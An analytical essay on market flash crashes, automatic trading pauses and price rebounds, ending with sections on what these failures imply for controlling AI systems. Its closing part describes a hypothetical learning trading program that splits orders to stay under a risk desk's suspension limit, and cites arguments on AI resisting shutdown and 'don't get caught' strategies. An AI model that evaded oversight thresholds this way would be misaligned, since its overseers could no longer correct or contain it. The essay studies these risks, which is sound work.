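An automatic pause removes the need for permission, but the evidence from the two crashes on whether it helps seems to conflict. In 2010 the E-mini began to recover after a five-second pause. In 2016 more than four fifths of the pound's fall came after the Chicago exchange had paused sterling futures for ten seconds.

US regulators concluded early that the pause had helped. In slides for a meeting in May 2010, the SEC and CFTC (2010) wrote "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality", referring to the exchange's pause rule. The E-mini also turned before SPY, the fund that tracks the same share index, as one would expect if the pause in the E-mini had started the recovery. But the E-mini may simply have led the market in both directions. According to a paper published by the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011), futures volume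 surged to eight times the fund's between 2:45 and 2:50, after adjustment, and most traders took this as a sign that futures were driving share prices.

The timing of the pause is weaker evidence that it caused the recovery than it seems. The rule paused trading only when the next trade would have pushed the price down sharply, which happens when almost no buyers are left. Such a pause will often come close to the lowest price, whether or not it causes the recovery. Low prices also attract buyers even without a pause. The pound recovered from its low although nobody had paused the spot market.

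In 2016 the fast price move and the options hedging could have deepened the fall at the same time as the pause, so the sequence does not prove that pauses do harm, either. The BIS nevertheless compares the pound's crash with the sharp fall in share prices on 24 August 2015, and suggests that halts on some venues but not others may have made both worse. This is plausible because a partial halt removes a price guide and a way of passing on risk while selling continues elsewhere. In 2010 the pause covered all trading in the E-mini. That difference could explain the opposite outcomes, but two crashes are too few to test it.

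A better test would compare days when a price move was just large enough to trigger a pause with days when it was slightly too small. If prices recovered equally well on both, that would suggest the pause did little to help.

The length of a pause also determines who can use it. An advisory committee to the CFTC and SEC thought that the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five or ten seconds is long enough for programs to reset and new orders to arrive, but far too short for a firm to investigate. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of longer pauses for shares in the S&P 500 index. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop across all US markets for the next five. Citigroup's trader needed only three and a half minutes to find and cancel the mistaken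 order, but first had to look at the right screen. A five-minute pause would have been long enough for that correction only if it had led somebody at the bank to check the bank's own orders.

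## What the price rebounds show and what they do not

The E-mini in 2010 and the pound in 2016 both regained most of their falls within about 20 minutes of the low, before anyone had found the cause. Late human intervention matters less if markets repair such damage by themselves, but a price can recover while trading is still difficult and the people who lost money have not got it back.

### Recovery of the price, of trading and of the money

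A price has recovered when it is back near its earlier level, and trading has recovered when people can again buy and sell the usual amounts at the usual cost. Losses have been recovered when the people who lost money have it back.

In the US Treasury market, the price once recovered long before trading conditions did. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose again. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so the price spiked and then fell back. Staff of the U.S. Treasury and other agencies found no clear cause, and wrote in a joint report that such a swing and reversal was unprecedented in the market's recent history. The swing took 12 minutes, but according to the BIS, trading conditions took about a week to return to normal.

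A share's price can recover without traders recovering the money they lost. In one hypothetical case, a share falls from $50 to $40 in a crash and returns to $50 an hour later. In another, a broker's faulty program buys a share so fast that the price rises from $50 to $60, then returns to $50 after the program stops.

| Who | What they did | Result once the price is back at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who kept calm | Held 1,000 shares throughout | No loss |
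| Investor with a stop-loss order | Sold 1,000 shares at $40 | $10,000 worse off |
| Buyer at the low | Bought 1,000 shares at $40 | $10,000 better off |
| Broker with the faulty program | Bought 1,000 shares at $55 on average | $5,000 worse off |

Both losses arise because prices return to their earlier levels. If the first stock had stayed at $40, the investor with the stop-loss order could have bought the shares back for what they sold for. At $50, buying them back costs $10,000 more. The broker's loss also appears only when the price falls back, since at $60 its shares were worth more than it had paid. Knight lost money largely in this way.

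### Why prices come back

A price rebounds because somebody buys while others are selling. That buyer needs an opinion about what the asset is worth, uncommitted money, and usually time to check whether real news caused the fall.

Suppose a trader believes that a falling price will either return to V or drop further to L, and let q be the probability that it returns. Buying at price P gains V − P in one case and loses P − L in the other. The purchase is profitable on average if:

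q > (P − L) ÷ (V − L)

For the pound in 2016, V might be the starting price of $1.26. If L is $1.10 (an invented figure), the formula gives these thresholds.

| Price of the pound | Lowest q at which buying is profitable |
|---|---|
| $1.24 | 88% |
| $1.20 | 63% |
| $1.18 | 50% |
| $1.15 | 31% |

At $1.24 a trader should buy only if nearly certain of a rebound, while at $1.15 it is worth buying even if a rebound is less likely than not. A fall can therefore attract buyers before anyone understands it. But if traders take the low price as a sign of a catastrophe they have not heard about, they lower q or L, and the price has to fall further before they will buy.

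Checking has the opposite effect. A trader who starts at 50% and becomes 90% sure after reading the news and comparing prices on several platforms will pay up to about $1.24 instead of $1.18. These checks take minutes, and the pound fell for 38 seconds, so it is not surprising that it overshot and recovered later.

A trader who has borrowed to bet on a rise may be sure that the price will recover and still have to sell, for lack of cash to meet an immediate demand from the lender or the exchange. The E-mini recovered in 2010 when enough buyers were willing to keep what they bought.

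### The argument that the rebounds show resilience

The record of 2016 best supports this view. The BIS found no material losses at any bank or other firm whose failure would endanger the financial system. Hardly any of the disturbance spread to other markets. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to about its normal size, and trading resumed normally on the Sunday evening. Even on the night of the crash, traders could exchange large sums.

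Several firms told the BIS that they had adjusted their risk limits and trading methods in response to the Swiss franc's sudden rise in January 2015. On this reading, shocks make the market safer because firms that suffer losses set better limits and lose less in the next shock.

A market can also recover without anyone diagnosing the program that caused the fall, whereas Knight's technology team had to find the right fault in the right system. Thousands of people with their own money can each decide that a price is too low and buy. If enough of them are right, for whatever reason, the price will rise and they will earn a profit.

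This is a serious argument, but the evidence from 2016 supports a narrower claim than general resilience. Some firms were safe because they had stopped trading, and the BIS warned that if firms protect themselves further by reacting earlier to signs of trouble, each may be acting sensibly but together they may make the market worse. The lessons of 2015 may therefore have made banks safer while also making the next fall in prices steeper.

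Losses at systemic institutions are also only part of the harm. When a bank carries out a customer's stop-loss order at a terrible price, the customer loses the money, so a survey of large banks will not capture that loss.

### Why a collection of flash events cannot settle the matter

The BIS describes flash events as typically V-shaped, with a fast and exceptionally large price move, up or down, that news cannot fully explain, followed by a return. Anyone who selects events by this shape will find that prices returned, because the return is part of the shape.

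Suppose, for illustration, that a market has 100 very fast falls in ten years and that 60 of them reverse within the hour. A researcher who collects flash events would find only those 60. If only 20 had reversed, the researcher would find only those 20. Every event collected would have reversed in both cases, although a trader who bought during every fast fall would do well in the first case and probably badly in the second.

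A fall that doesn't reverse tends to be recorded as a correction or a sell-off rather than a flash crash. The condition that no news explains the fall excludes more cases, because people can often find news to explain a price that stayed low.

To learn how often fast falls reverse, a researcher would have to select them based only on the fall itself and then count the reversals. The definition that Johnson and colleagues used for sub-second crashes allows this, because it refers only to the number of falls, their total size and their speed. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) assembles 66 crash-like events in one bitcoin contract between June 2020 and December 2024, with prices and orders at intervals of a tenth of a second. Counting the reversals in such a collection would be informative, provided that nobody had picked the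 events for their reversals.

People face the same uncertainty during the event. At 00:07:15 on 7 October 2016, no trader could know whether the pound's fall would turn out to be a flash event or the start of a lasting decline. Someone who has to decide whether to stop a program cannot wait to see whether the price rebounds.

### Fast moves outside the three failures

The BIS compared the pound's crash with other sudden currency moves, which differ in how much of the move reversed. It chose them as similar cases, so they are not a random sample.

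| Date | Market | Fast move | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | Japanese yen against the dollar | Rose about 4% in 25 minutes | The BIS gives no figure for a return |
| January 2015 | Swiss franc against the euro | Rose about 41% in 20 minutes | Gave up over 60% of the rise in the next 20 minutes |
| March 2015 | Euro against the dollar | Rose about 2% in a matter of minutes | Mostly reversed |
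| August 2015 | New Zealand dollar against the yen | Fell about 10% in two minutes | Recovered fully within 35 minutes |
| January 2016 | South African rand against the dollar | Fell about 8% in ten minutes | Recovered 75% of the fall within four hours |

The franc rose on 15 January 2015 because the Swiss National Bank announced that it would stop holding the currency below a fixed value against the euro. Automated market makers withdrew, and several banks' electronic prices could not keep up with the market. The central bank then offered to trade within a range of prices, which the BIS says gave others the confidence to return. It was unusually well equipped to do this, since it could create as many francs as it wanted to sell and knew its own policy better than anyone. Even so, the franc was still up to about 16% above its old level after 40 minutes (author's calculation), and a complete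 return would have been a mistake because there was real news behind the move.

No such news explained the rand's fall, and no central bank steadied the currency. The BIS's contacts pointed to private investors in Asia reducing their holdings, and the BIS thinks options hedging and stop-loss orders made the fall worse at a quiet hour. The rand's fall was much like the pound's nine months later, except in speed. The pound regained in minutes about the same share of its loss that the rand regained in hours. An importer who had to pay a bill in dollars that night might have been able to wait out the pound's crash, but waiting four hours for the rand to recover would have been harder.

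Share prices took far longer to recover in 1987. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6% on 19 October and took nearly two years to regain its August high. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell futures as share prices fell, much as option dealers had to sell pounds in 2016. Rule-driven selling is therefore not always followed by a quick rebound. A list of flash events would leave out 1987 because the fall lasted all day and prices did not recover promptly.

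### The crypto crash of October 2025

On 10 October 2025 the US government announced a possible additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices fell in many markets. They fell especially sharply in cryptocurrencies, where much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let people make bets many times larger than their deposits.

Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and bets $10,000 on a price rise. A 10% fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange closes the bet a little earlier, for instance at a 9% fall. The sale that closes the bet pushes the price down towards the level at which the exchange closes the next trader's bet.

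Estimates of these forced closures differ widely. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) puts them at over $19 billion within 24 hours, the most ever in a day. Amberdata, which sells market data, counted $9.89 billion by 03:00 UTC the next day in *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, including $3.2 billion in a single minute. The two counts cover different periods and perhaps different exchanges. Both measure the size of the bets, which is much larger than the money lost. If every trader had bet ten times the deposit, as in Chitra's example, deposits of about $1.9 billion would have backed the $19 billion of bets.

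Bitcoin fell from $121,000 to $107,000, according to a report by the exchange BitMEX (summarised in CoinMarketCap's *October Crypto Crash Left Market Makers Holding Coins, BitMEX Reports*). AMINA Bank's *Market Update* (2025) gives a low of $102,000 and a price of $115,000 by 15 October. Bitcoin had therefore regained 57% or 68% of its fall in five days, depending on the low used (author's calculation).

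But the rebound did not last. On 1 December bitcoin dropped to $83,824, far below either figure for the October low, in a sell-off that had entered its third month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Downturn Wipes Out Nearly $1 Billion in Levered Bets* (2025). The later decline may have had its own causes, since BIS's *Volatility challenges risk-taking* (2025) suggests that investors had become warier of speculative assets in general. The recovery would have looked fairly good in mid-October, but by December it had disappeared.

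Most of the losses fell on people who had bet on rising prices. CryptoSlate's *How $150 billion was liquidated from crypto market in 2025* cites estimates that such bets made up 85% to 90% of the forced closures, and SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, on a law firm's blog, reports at least 1.6 million affected accounts. Bitcoin's partial rebound did not recover the losses on bets that exchanges had already closed.

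Some of the winners lost money too. If closing the losing bets does not raise enough to pay everyone, an exchange can cover the gap by closing profitable bets early, which is called auto-deleveraging. By Chitra's count, the exchange Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the total at $2.047 billion and finds that the closures were concentrated within five minutes.

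Hyperliquid's program followed a published rule, and no person had to approve the closures. Chitra estimates that the program took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. The estimate depends on Chitra's own model of how much was necessary. If the estimate is about right, the automatic safeguard acted in time but still did avoidable damage, and nobody could reverse the closures afterwards.

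Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, called the crash a stress test that the market had broadly passed, unlike in 2022, when large crypto companies failed. Wright is an executive at LMAX Group, which runs trading venues and has an interest in this conclusion. White, a critic of the industry, called the crash a dress rehearsal for a systemic crisis in the newsletter *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Wright's comparison with 2022 is fair for companies, but it sets a low standard for 1.6 million account holders. White's forecast could be right, but a crash that stayed mostly within crypto is weak evidence for it.

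### Silver in January 2026

Silver's price did not rebound quickly after mechanical selling. It doubled in 2025 and rose by more than half in January 2026. On 30 January it dropped by as much as 36%, its largest one-day fall on record, according to *Silver rout worsened by ‘destabilizing’ leveraged ETF spree, BIS says*. Market Index puts the largest drop during the day at 35% and reports that silver closed 26% down at $85, which means it recovered only about a quarter of the fall by the close. In March, ForkLog put silver's loss since the January correction at 34%.

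BIS's *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026) found the crash hard to explain by changes in the economy and pointed to forced sales. Exchanges demanded larger deposits from people who had borrowed to bet on silver, which probably forced many of them to sell. Leveraged funds, which promise investors a multiple of silver's daily return, also had to sell.

A hypothetical fund that promises double silver's daily return shows why. It has $100 of investors' money and holds $200 of silver. If silver falls by 30%, the holding is worth $140 and the investors' money shrinks to $40. To offer double the return the next day, the fund should hold only $80 of silver, so it sells $60 worth into the falling market. If silver regains its whole loss the next day, a rise of about 43%, the fund earns about $34. The investors then have about $74, a loss of 26%, even though silver is back at its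 original price.

The forced selling resembled the earlier cases, but calling a rebound a recovery assumes that the earlier price was right, and for silver that is doubtful. Private investors had driven much of the rise, partly through the same leveraged funds. If silver was overpriced at its January high, the crash corrected the mistake, however roughly. Market Index puts silver's gain for the year at 68% before the crash, and even the closing price of $85 was well above the level at the start of January.

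### Lasting effects and a price that does not come back

The BIS found relatively limited evidence that flash events had lasting effects on trading costs or on how much people used the market to hedge. The longest disruption in its comparison was the Treasury market's week of poor conditions. The pound's market recovered appreciably by the next day, although options prices showed for some days that traders expected larger swings than before. In the following weeks, several retail trading platforms demanded larger deposits from customers trading the pound, which may have encouraged caution but tied up more of the customers' money.

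It is harder to say whether investors leave because of such events. Americans withdrew money from US share funds for months after the Flash Crash, but they were also worried about the European debt crisis, so the withdrawals alone do not show how much the crash contributed.

The October 2025 crash is a slightly better comparison because it hit many exchanges at once. By the end of November, the value of open contracts was still down by nearly 50% on Hyperliquid but had returned to its earlier level on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and on a smaller rival. Chitra reports that many people blamed the drop on Hyperliquid's aggressive early closures of profitable bets. Yet Chitra's own analysis suggests that Binance overused the same procedure far more, and Binance kept its traders. Competition from newer exchanges or some other factor probably explains at least part of the difference.

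BitMEX said in its annual report, according to CoinMarketCap, that the crash had left market makers holding coins and led to the most challenging trading conditions since 2022. A market maker holding those coins has less money to buy with in the next crash, so one crash can make the next one worse. BitMEX is itself an exchange, and its claim needs checking against data from others.

The BIS also warned that a future flash event, unlike those it studied, might not correct itself and could leave a market at a new price that nothing in the economy justifies. Market makers might then charge more for trading, and companies that hedge with currency contracts might stop for fear that a brief disturbance would trigger the contracts at a meaningless price.

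A small, temporary version of this occurred on Binance on 10 October 2025 with USDe, a token that is supposed to be worth one dollar. *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance while it kept its value elsewhere. According to the news site CoinDesk, which the post cites, Binance valued USDe using its own trading, so the low price there was treated as evidence of what the token was worth, and USDe stayed below a dollar on Binance for a few hours.

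The price took a few hours to recover, which was too long for people who had pledged USDe as security for loans. Suppose somebody had borrowed $8,000 against 10,000 USDe. When the price falls to 65 cents, the tokens are worth $6,500, less than the loan, and the exchange sells them. The borrower no longer owns them when the price returns to a dollar.

The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that Binance paid about $283 million to users hurt by price drops in USDe and two other assets. The price rebound had not made up these users' losses, and they got their money back because Binance chose to pay. Binance says the general crash came before the drops in these three assets, but a reader commenting under the New York Fed's post argues that the false price on Binance set off the wave of forced sales. The post itself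 puts more weight on investors redeeming USDe, whose total market value fell by more than 13%.

Traders could tell that 65 cents was wrong because other exchanges showed a price close to a dollar and the token had a declared value. Bitcoin, silver and the pound have no declared value. When a crash reaches every venue, there is also no undisturbed price to compare with. If one of them settled at a wrong level, people would probably find a reason for it and leave the episode off lists of flash events.

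## What the cases show about software without goals and about AI systems

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with goals of their own, because a system pursuing a goal may act to prevent people from switching it off. Software without goals does not work against people in this way, but this does not mean that they can always correct it in time. Knight's failure and the Flash Crash are useful tests of whether they can. The pound's fall in 2016 is less useful, because nobody knows who or what started the selling.

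### What "without goals" means

The fund company's program in 2010 and Knight's router both had goals in a weak sense. The program had to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of trading volume, and the router had to fill customers' orders. A thermostat has a goal in the same sense, since it compares a reading with a target and switches the heating on or off.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass human abilities, describes how an ideal agent pursues a goal in a stronger sense. The agent has a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number for its desirability. For every action open to it, the agent estimates how probable each state would become and calculates:

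expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of a state after the action × utility of that state)

It then takes the action with the highest result. No real machine can do this in full because there are too many possible states, but a system can approximate it.

Suppose such an agent had been selling the fund company's contracts, and its utility function counted only the money lost through bad prices. In this invented example, selling quickly costs $20 million if buyers are plentiful and $200 million if they are scarce, while selling slowly costs $50 million either way. If the agent puts the chance of scarce buyers at 10%, selling quickly has an expected cost of $38 million, so it sells quickly. If the falling price raises its estimate to 40%, the expected cost rises to $92 million, so it slows down.

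The real program made no such comparison. It followed its volume rule and had no forecast of the price, no alternative actions and no representation of the people who had started it. Power Peg, the old function in Knight's router, did even less, because its count of completed shares no longer worked.

One practical test of whether a system has a goal is what it does when it is blocked. After the Chicago exchange's five-second pause, the sell program went on selling E-minis under the same rule and did not look for another market. Knight's router comes closer to having a goal, because it sent orders to whichever venues had shares available, among those Knight had connected it to. When Knight's staff removed the new code from seven servers, they caused Power Peg to start running on those too. Somebody watching only the orders could have mistaken this for a program spreading to escape a repair.

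It is less clear that the other programs in the Flash Crash were software without goals. Bostrom notes that some trading systems follow complicated strategies that adapt to market conditions, and the firms keep their designs secret. The 16 high-frequency accounts traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before, which suggests but does not prove that they followed fixed rules.

A program can learn without having any plans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes adaptive agents from non-adaptive ones. A non-adaptive agent's actions change with its surroundings, but its strategy stays fixed. In an adaptive agent, a learning algorithm changes the strategy as well. The sell program was non-adaptive, because its orders changed every minute but its rule never did.

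### The argument from the two failures

The argument against the reassuring inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The fund company's program and Knight's router had no goals of their own in the stronger sense.
2. Both did serious harm.
3. People did not correct either failure until most of the harm had happened.
4. The absence of goals therefore does not guarantee that people will correct a failure in time.

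Knight's failure supports every premise. The firm lost over $460 million and its independence, and most of the loss probably built up after its staff had noticed the trouble. The Flash Crash is a weaker example. The seller's program did what its owner had told it to do, so one can deny that there was a fault to correct, and economists still dispute how much of the crash the program caused. Even so, the seller lost an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million, and nobody stopped the program.

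Knight's case alone refutes a guarantee that people will correct software without goals in time, since a guarantee allows no exceptions. Investigators write long reports about spectacular failures and not about the ones that staff fix in a minute. That bias would make any estimate of how often people are too late unreliable, but it doesn't affect this argument. Even if staff caught 999 of every 1,000 serious faults in trading programs, the argument would still be sound, and people would still usually correct such software in time.

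Whether people can correct such software also depends on what "can" means. Knight's case doesn't contradict the claim that a well-prepared firm could do so, because a simple limit on the account would have blocked the orders within seconds or minutes. But it refutes the claim that the people actually in charge will manage it, which is the claim that matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a piece of software.

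### Whether the controls were simply poor

The facts largely support the objection that Knight was careless and that its failure is evidence about carelessness. The SEC found that a simple check by a second technician could have prevented the event, and in 2022 Citigroup's controls stopped or suspended about 94% of a far larger mistaken order.

Knight's controls were poor, but an outsider could hardly have known that. The firm handled about a tenth of US share trading, and its compliance department had concluded that it satisfied a rule written to prevent this kind of error. Anyone who argues that good controls would have worked also has to explain how a firm or its regulator can tell beforehand that the controls are good.

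Some researchers doubt that good controls would always be enough. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report by the Center for a New American Security, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads before people have time to react. Scharre's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where the machinery had no goals either.

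| Failure | Time people needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 8 minutes to find a valve that was wrongly closed, 2 hours 20 minutes to find one that was stuck open | Partial meltdown, no deaths, a $1 billion clean-up |
| Apollo 13, 1970 | 17 minutes to find the source of the strange instrument readings | The crew survived |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Nearly 14 minutes to notice, find and cancel the order | A loss of $48 million |
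| Knight, 2012 | About 45 minutes until the trading stopped | A loss of over $460 million |

At Three Mile Island, automatic safeguards and the operators reacted within 13 seconds. But the control room had about 2,000 alarms, a repair tag hid one indicator light, and another light had failed. Some of the operators' corrections turned out to be wrong, like Knight's removal of its new code. Scharre argues that it would be improper to call the operators' mistakes human error, because they could not have known better.

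Perrow's theory fits the Flash Crash well, because most of the programs worked as their owners intended and the damage came from their combination. It fits Knight badly, because a missed server and an unconnected limit are ordinary faults that routine checks would have caught.

At Citigroup, automatic blocks did most of the correcting, and the trader needed 14 minutes to deal with what they had let through. The objection about controls therefore supports the claim that machines can stop other machines in time more than the claim that people can. Bostrom draws this lesson from the five-second pause in 2010. He points out that the pause worked because somebody had foreseen that a crash could be too fast for people to stop, and he contrasts such "automatically executing safety functionality" with supervision while a system is running.

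Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists who are much less worried about advanced AI, recommend similar methods in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people can and should keep control of AI as they have of earlier technologies. They expect little from requiring a person to approve every action, since that person tends to start approving actions without checking them. The Citigroup trader did this when overriding hundreds of warnings with one click. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer circuit breakers, automatic fallback to a safe state when a system malfunctions, actions that people can reverse, and limits that give each system only the access it needs. They add that where a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers are good at building narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

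### What limited the harm

The damage in all three cases was also limited. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) acknowledges that the Flash Crash caused no deaths and no loss of human autonomy. Even Knight survived under new owners, so Min's study of algorithmic trading, *Systemic failures and organizational risk*, slightly overstates the episode by calling it a collapse.

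Scharre's report offers a way to work out where such limits come from. It defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before anybody corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long correction takes. Most of these factors have equivalents in trading.

| | Fund company's program, 2010 | Knight's router, 2012 |
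|---|---|---|
| Time before correction | Nobody stopped it | About 45 minutes |
| Speed | About 2,600 contracts a minute before the low and 7,300 after it | About 1,500 completed trades a second |
| Ammunition | 75,000 contracts | No limit in the program |
| Reach | One futures contract, with effects on shares through arbitrage | 154 stocks |

The fund company's program stopped by itself after its last contract, whereas Knight's router had no such end point. That difference had nothing to do with goals. The harm in 2010 was limited because a person had entered the number of contracts to sell. The harm at Knight would have kept growing until somebody stopped the router or the firm's money and credit ran out.

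Weapons without goals can also be hard to recall. Scharre compares a homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes with the Harpy, a weapon that searches for enemy radars for more than two and a half hours and destroys itself along with the one it finds. A flaw in target recognition would be more dangerous in the Harpy, because the Harpy has longer to find a wrong target and its operators may not be able to call it back. The flaw would be more dangerous still in a drone carrying several missiles.

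In another case, people did limit the damage. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, out of 11 engagements. After the first, the army kept the batteries on standby. The second came nine days later, when an operator responded to a false missile warning by making a battery ready, without realising that it was set to fire automatically. Scharre credits human control with preventing many more such accidents, though it did not prevent these two.

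### What writers on AI have taken from the cases

Several writers use the Flash Crash as a warning about what simple programs can do. An essay republished in OODA Loop's *Artificial intelligence isn't a threat yet* (2015) says that "a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to do a lot of damage" and blames flash crashes on small bugs that are hard to eliminate. That explanation fits Knight's failure better than the Flash Crash, in which no major program is known to have had a bug. An interviewee in IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) speaks of an algorithm that "went crazy", which is misleading for the same reason.

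In Bostrom's more accurate version, the program kept following a reasonable instruction after the assumption behind it, that volume indicates liquidity, had failed. "The algorithm just does what it does," he writes. He calls his account of the crash a digression, because the programs were not particularly intelligent and the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence.

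*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* goes further and treats the crash as a "historical precedent for gradual loss of control". The market collapsed in minutes, but firms had taken years to hand trading over to programs, so a sudden disaster does not require a sudden advance in technology. Knight's failure is stronger evidence for this, since the defect in Power Peg went unnoticed for seven years. The crash is a precedent for risk that builds up unseen, but "loss of control" is a strong term for it because people were able to take control back. Most shares were trading normally again within half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening.

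Some writers compare flash crashes with war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a "flash war", in which countries' automated defences respond to one another too quickly for people to step in. It notes that the market soon recovered in 2010 but a war might do catastrophic harm. Scharre makes the same comparison in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). The main reason war would be worse, given in his CNAS report, is that there is "no arbiter" to call a time-out. Scharre has also used Knight's story. According to AI and Faith's review of his book *Army of None*, he sees high-frequency trading as a possible analogue for autonomous weapons because both involve fast contests between opponents in uncontrolled surroundings.

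Markets also differ from war because low prices attract buyers. Nobody could halt trading in the pound on every venue during the 2016 flash crash, yet the pound recovered because traders could profit by buying at the low price. A war between machines would have no arbiter to halt it and nobody who could profit by absorbing an attack.

The comparison is weaker where it depends on speed. Hammond and colleagues write that competition forces traders to use programs "much faster than their human overseers", which makes it harder for people to react when things go wrong. This happened in the last second of the E-mini's fall, but Knight's staff had time to act. Armies could fail as Knight did, with enough time but no rule for using it. They could also put a person between the warning and the response. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's report of five incoming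 American missiles was false.

### Whether regulation solves the problem

Narayanan and Kapoor write that when people find highly consequential new uses for AI, "we can and must regulate them". They cite the Flash Crash as "a good example" because it led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers.

The record partly supports them. A month after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of pauses for individual shares, and the market access rule followed. Scharre reports that exchanges' circuit breakers went off more than 1,000 times on a single day in August 2015, so the new safeguards were used in practice. Markets also have records of every order, and exchanges can cancel trades.

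The same cases show how slowly the lessons of one failure are applied to prevent the next. Knight failed a year after the market access rule took effect, the spot currency market still had no trading pauses in 2016, and Citigroup extended its New York block to London only after its 2022 mistake. Each remedy addressed the previous failure, but the next one took another form or happened in another market. New rules after 2010 similarly made trade cancellations more predictable, but as a result the exchange cancelled few of Knight's trades.

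In markets this pattern is tolerable, because losses of a few hundred million dollars are survivable and teach people something. It would be a poor way to learn about a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor partly recognize this. They list reasons why their optimism about accidents might be wrong, including an AI system that controls almost every consumer device, and they exclude military AI from their analysis. They disagree with Scharre less than it seems, because he applies the cases to military AI.

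### Software that never resisted

Neither Knight's router nor the fund company's program worked against the people who might have stopped it. One can argue that this is a reason for more worry, because if people were late when nothing opposed them, they will be even later when something does.

This would follow if everything else stayed the same, but a more capable system might not have made these mistakes. The invented agent that weighed costs slowed down when buyers became scarce, whereas the real program sped up. Scharre notes that people can ignore an order that makes no sense, while autonomous systems lack the flexibility to consider the wider context. A clerk told to buy 500 shares would have stopped long before 50,000, and so might a system that understood the order's purpose. Greater capability could therefore prevent failures like Knight's but cause others that are harder to correct,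 and the cases cannot show which effect would be larger.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that the 2010 flash crash involved algorithms, not AI agents. It expects agents to have "even more flexible means of exploiting such situations", and perhaps to cause instability on purpose. This is a reasonable conjecture, but a crash among simple programs is not evidence for it.

### Systems that adapt to intervention

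The largest gap in the evidence is about systems that change their behaviour when people intervene. Power Peg ran the same way before and after every attempt to repair it, so a correct repair would have ended the problem permanently.

A learning program could undo a repair without planning to. Suppose a developer rewards a trading program for completing orders quickly, and a risk desk suspends any order that trades more than 10,000 contracts a minute. The program tries different speeds and settles at 9,900, where it finishes soonest, because at 12,000 it loses time to suspensions and at 8,000 it trades too slowly. If it can split an order in two, it will learn to do that as well, and sell 19,800 contracts a minute without triggering a suspension. It does this without any representation of the risk desk. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue more generally that a system following the rule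 "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, and that competition may favour the first.

This also changes the arithmetic of correction. Let C be the minutes that staff need to notice the new behaviour and block it, and L the minutes that the program needs to learn a way round the block. If the cycle repeats, the share of time during which the program does harm is:

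C ÷ (C + L)

With C at 30 minutes and L at 90, the share is 25%. If the program learns in 10 minutes instead, the share rises to 75%, even though the staff are no slower. For a program that doesn't learn, L is infinite, and a correct repair lasts. The formula assumes that there is always another way round a repair, which good controls might prevent.

Hammond and colleagues collect evidence that such learning is possible, mostly from small artificial settings. In one experiment, agents trained by playing hide and seek learned to use tools in sophisticated ways. In another, an agent learned to manipulate others over a shared communication channel. Learning programs can also behave differently together than alone. Q-learning, a standard method in which a program learns from rewards how good each action is, reliably finds the best strategy under modest conditions when one program learns by itself.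 When several programs with partly conflicting interests use it, they can cycle among strategies without settling on one. Testing a single program would not reveal this, just as testing the fund company's program in a calm market would not have revealed the crash.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require enforced pauses, limits on how often systems update, or a return to earlier strategies once behaviour crosses a threshold. Pauses have a mixed record. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version is safe under present conditions. When Knight's staff restored the previous version of their software, they spread the fault from one server to eight.

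AI developers have had at least one failure that resembles Knight's. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recount that OpenAI researchers were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text when somebody accidentally reversed the sign of the reward during a code clean-up. The training then rewarded the opposite of what the researchers wanted, and the system produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight without anybody stopping it. As at Knight, a small coding error and the lack of an automatic stop were enough to cause the failure. The harm was slight because the system was still in training, and the researchers could presumably discard the result.

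### Many users of one model

In 2012 a program failed at one firm, Knight Capital. Many firms may come to rely on the same AI model, and a single flaw could then affect them all at once.

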